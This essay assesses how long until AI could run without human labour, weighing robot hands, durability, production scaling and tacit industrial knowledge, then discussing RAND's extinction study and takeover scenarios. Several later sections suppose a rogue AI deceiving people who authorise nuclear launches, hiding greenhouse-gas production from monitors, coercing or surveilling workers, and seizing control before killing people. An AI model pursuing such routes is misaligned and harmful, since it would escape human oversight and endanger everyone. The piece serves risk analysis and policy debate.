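In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He also thinks a rogue AI would struggle to build an army unnoticed.

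Lee and Cotra disagree partly about whether hardware or software does more to limit today's humanoid robots. Lee points to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He thinks no current robot comes close. Cotra suspects the software is the bigger obstacle.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives her some support in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that workers have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have operated by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These cases are good evidence that a crude hand can do skilled work if a capable mind controls it. They don't show that it can do every job in a mine or a chip factory. Lee himself thinks cheap,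 reliable robots with poor hands could manage most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them.

Durability may be the harder problem. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in

30,000 / 30 = 1,000 hours ≈ 6 weeks

Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If it worked all 168 hours of that week at $30 an hour, it would do $5,040 worth of work. Nobody would buy a second robot unless the repair was cheap.

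Durability also determines how many robots a given factory can keep in the field. If people scrap robots when they break, then after enough years of steady production

robots in service = robots built per year × years each one lasts

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The world's current supply of planetary reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030.

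| Humanoids built per year | In service if each lasts a week | If each lasts a year | If each lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 310 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 500,000 | 9,600 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 10 million | 190,000 | 10 million | 100 million |

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that keeps AI running. A robot working around the clock could replace more than one of them, and many of the robots would not be humanoid. But ten million robots a year would still be far too few if each lasted only a week.

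### How fast production could grow

Humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The speed matters a great deal, however. Going from 16,000 a year to 10 million takes

log₂(10,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 9.3 doublings

That takes less than five years if production doubles every six months, about nine years if it doubles every year, and about 19 if it doubles every two years. A fairly ordinary disagreement about growth could therefore explain much of the gap between a ten-year forecast and a twenty-year one. It can't explain Lee's median of 50 years, which also reflects doubts about hands, repairs and leftover tasks.

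Lee bases his caution on machines he has reported on. Six years before the interview, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked well and needed no breakthrough, yet the company has grown more slowly than he expected. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but closing most of the remaining gap took much longer than anyone could predict.

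Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory also takes time, from six to nine months for a fast project in China to two years or more in most Western countries. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take roughly 20 car factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. So the first large wave of robots would depend on human labour. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots that build more robots, which could make later waves considerably faster.

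Binder used US government tables from 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. He estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, but that the first doubling of the whole economy would take several years because almost none of the necessary robots exist yet. He assumes AI that can do any cognitive job a person can, which he says current systems are not close to, but no new science beyond that.

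He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. During that time, the economy would grow at an unheard-of speed but would still stop if the people left. Fast growth in robot production is therefore poor evidence that AI has become independent of people. Lee expects something similar on a longer timescale, with specialised machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person carrying parts to the machine or mending it when it breaks.

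### What the textbooks leave out

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings particular machines need, and many have never had to write this down. AI systems that had killed everyone would face the same problem in nearly every industry at once.

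Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating chip factories would be profitable. She also argues that future systems may learn much faster than today's. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer is stronger for chip factories than for their thousands of suppliers. Clara Collier, the interviewer, observed that a maker of some obscure component might have little reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and conversation together from very broad training. That is possible, but her forecast then depends on a kind of robot that nobody has built yet. Lee also doubts that replacing workers would speed up a chip factory much, since he thinks people are mostly there to deal with unexpected faults.

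Cotra and Lee would both track the number and quality of humanoid robots, and Lee would also track their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of producing AI, count the people it requires and update that count each year. The count would be more useful than another forecast because it would show how much protection AI's dependence on people provides now.

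### Growing machines instead of building them

An AI might not need humanoid robots. Living things copy themselves from common materials without quarries or foundries, and Cotra thinks very advanced AI might develop small, partly biological machines that do the same. She can't rule this out for the next decade, which is one reason her forecast timeline is shorter than Lee's.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually. He compares the task to building an artificial bird. Engineers have made aircraft that outperform birds in many respects, but none that is as efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. A hand that heals after a cut may similarly need technology that takes decades to develop.

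In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee, reviewing the book in Understanding AI, sees a tension between this guess and the early chapters, where they argue that some systems, such as neural networks and the products of evolution, are too complicated for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. If that is true of living things, an AI would also have to run experiments, which take time and often fail.

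Lee's point makes a one-week timeline implausible, but it doesn't rule out the biological route, because a superintelligence could presumably predict more than people can. Bacteria prove that self-copying machinery is possible, but we can't infer from them how long an AI would take to design its own.

### When AI directs human workers

Full self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy. In one of them, AI still needs people for physical work but no longer needs their expertise. Workers wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI guides them through each step, so unskilled people can do work that would otherwise require chip engineers.

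Lee believes this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a version in which AI designs the robots and manages the people who build them. Ordinary employment already works somewhat like this, since a quarry worker doesn't need to know who will use the quartz.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an arrangement would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more realistic, because the jobs are spread over the world. If a factory needs material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Technicians also climb poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and they can't all live in one town.

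The number of workers an AI needs determines how much cooperation it would need. If one person in 100,000 would willingly work for an AI that had turned against everyone else, a world of eight billion people would supply about 80,000 volunteers. That would be more than enough if the AI needed 1,000 workers, but far too few if it needed 20 million. Volunteers would also have to be in the right places, so they could fill a need only if it were smaller than 80,000. An AI could add people who worked for wages, under threat or without knowing whom they were working for. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live under such a system, and a workforce of millions would have many chances to refuse.

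Forecasts of when AI will be fully self-sufficient can therefore be falsely reassuring. Even if Lee is right that robots won't replace people for 50 years, an AI might be able to manage with a small, obedient workforce decades earlier.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then used three familiar dangers to look for a scenario that would disprove this.

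Even if an AI fired every nuclear warhead at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The world also has too few warheads to contaminate all its farmland. The study still treated some routes to nuclear war as serious risks, including an AI deceiving the people who can authorise a launch.

The team judged disease a plausible threat. The main obstacle would be survivors, because isolated communities would shut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to find and reach every one of them.

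Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since some people could move as far as the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable, but an AI would have to hide their production from international monitoring.

None of these scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. The researchers thought an AI would need four things, the last of which is the ability to keep operating without human support. They included it because no single attack would kill everyone. After society began to collapse, the AI would still have to pursue the survivors while the people who ran its power stations were dead or in hiding.

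This requirement is close to Cotra's milestone, but not quite the same. Self-sufficient AI could grow for centuries without people, whereas an AI that only wanted to finish killing them might need to last just a few years. Stored fuel, solar panels and spare parts might be enough for that. An AI that did not care about surviving afterwards would therefore need less independence than Cotra's definition requires.

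Vermeer argues against halting AI development in response to the findings, because people value its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in safety research, all of which would help against other threats too.

### Control first, extinction later

Critics object that the study covered only three known dangers, and that a much more intelligent system might find others. This is true but hard to use in an assessment, because nobody can estimate the difficulty of a plan that hasn't been thought of.

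Their better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's population, and the Dutch army surrendered under the threat of more raids. If an AI gained lasting control of the world in a similar way, it could keep people working for decades, build robots with their help, and then kill them if it still wanted to. RAND's calculations about nuclear winter and isolated survivors would then matter much less, because the survivors would have no government or army to protect them.

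The comparison is imperfect because Germany had soldiers to occupy the Netherlands, while an AI would need people or machines to enforce its orders. But the Dutch had allies abroad who eventually drove the Germans out, and humanity would have no such allies if it lost control everywhere.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast by the AI researcher David Dalrymple. He thought extinction was still 10 to 20 years away but that an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological influence over people, might be only one to five years away. These are one person's estimates, but they are consistent with each other, because an AI's need for human labour would delay extinction without necessarily delaying the loss of control.

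Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their book. They expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as it needs to. People have already built chip factories and industrial machines, so the AI would not have to invent them. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. They add that humanity started with nothing on the savannah and still built an industrial civilisation.

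That took humanity a very long time and a great many failures, so we can infer little from it about speed. But the claim about infrastructure depends on whether the AI can get people to keep the infrastructure running, not on speed. People might do so because they don't realise what the AI is doing or because stopping would harm them too much. Getting them to do this is much easier than replacing them. AI Impacts' essay and the supplement therefore contradict each other less than they first seem to, since an AI that depended on human workers would have good reason to keep them working.

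Lee's other objections still apply, because they don't depend on whether an AI needs people to maintain infrastructure such as power lines. Lee argues that a rogue AI would begin with few resources, that rival systems would be advising people, and that someone might notice what it was doing. These are reasons to doubt that an AI could seize control in the first place.

### Harm that leaves the workers in place

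An AI that steals money or data needs its servers to keep running, but the theft does not endanger them. Sabotage may not either. An AI running in one country could disable hospitals in another without affecting its own electricity supply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended completely on human labour, but this did not limit what they could steal.

AI's dependence on human labour and industry does not protect against a person who uses AI to kill, because a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon doesn't care whether data centres still have staff afterwards. RAND's findings suggest that such an attack would probably not cause extinction, but it could still kill millions of people.

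An AI that needed electricians would have a motive to keep them alive, but also to threaten them, watch them and stop them from leaving. Human rulers have likewise depended on the people they enslaved. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

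Workers who are hard to replace have some power over an AI. If tens of millions of people refused to repair the grid or staff the chip factories, they could eventually halt any AI without having to find its copies. But the same power stations supply hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators, so the strike would harm people at least as quickly as the AI, which might have its own generators. The workers would also have to agree to strike while an AI that controlled their communications tried to stop them. The strike would become less effective as robots replaced repair workers.
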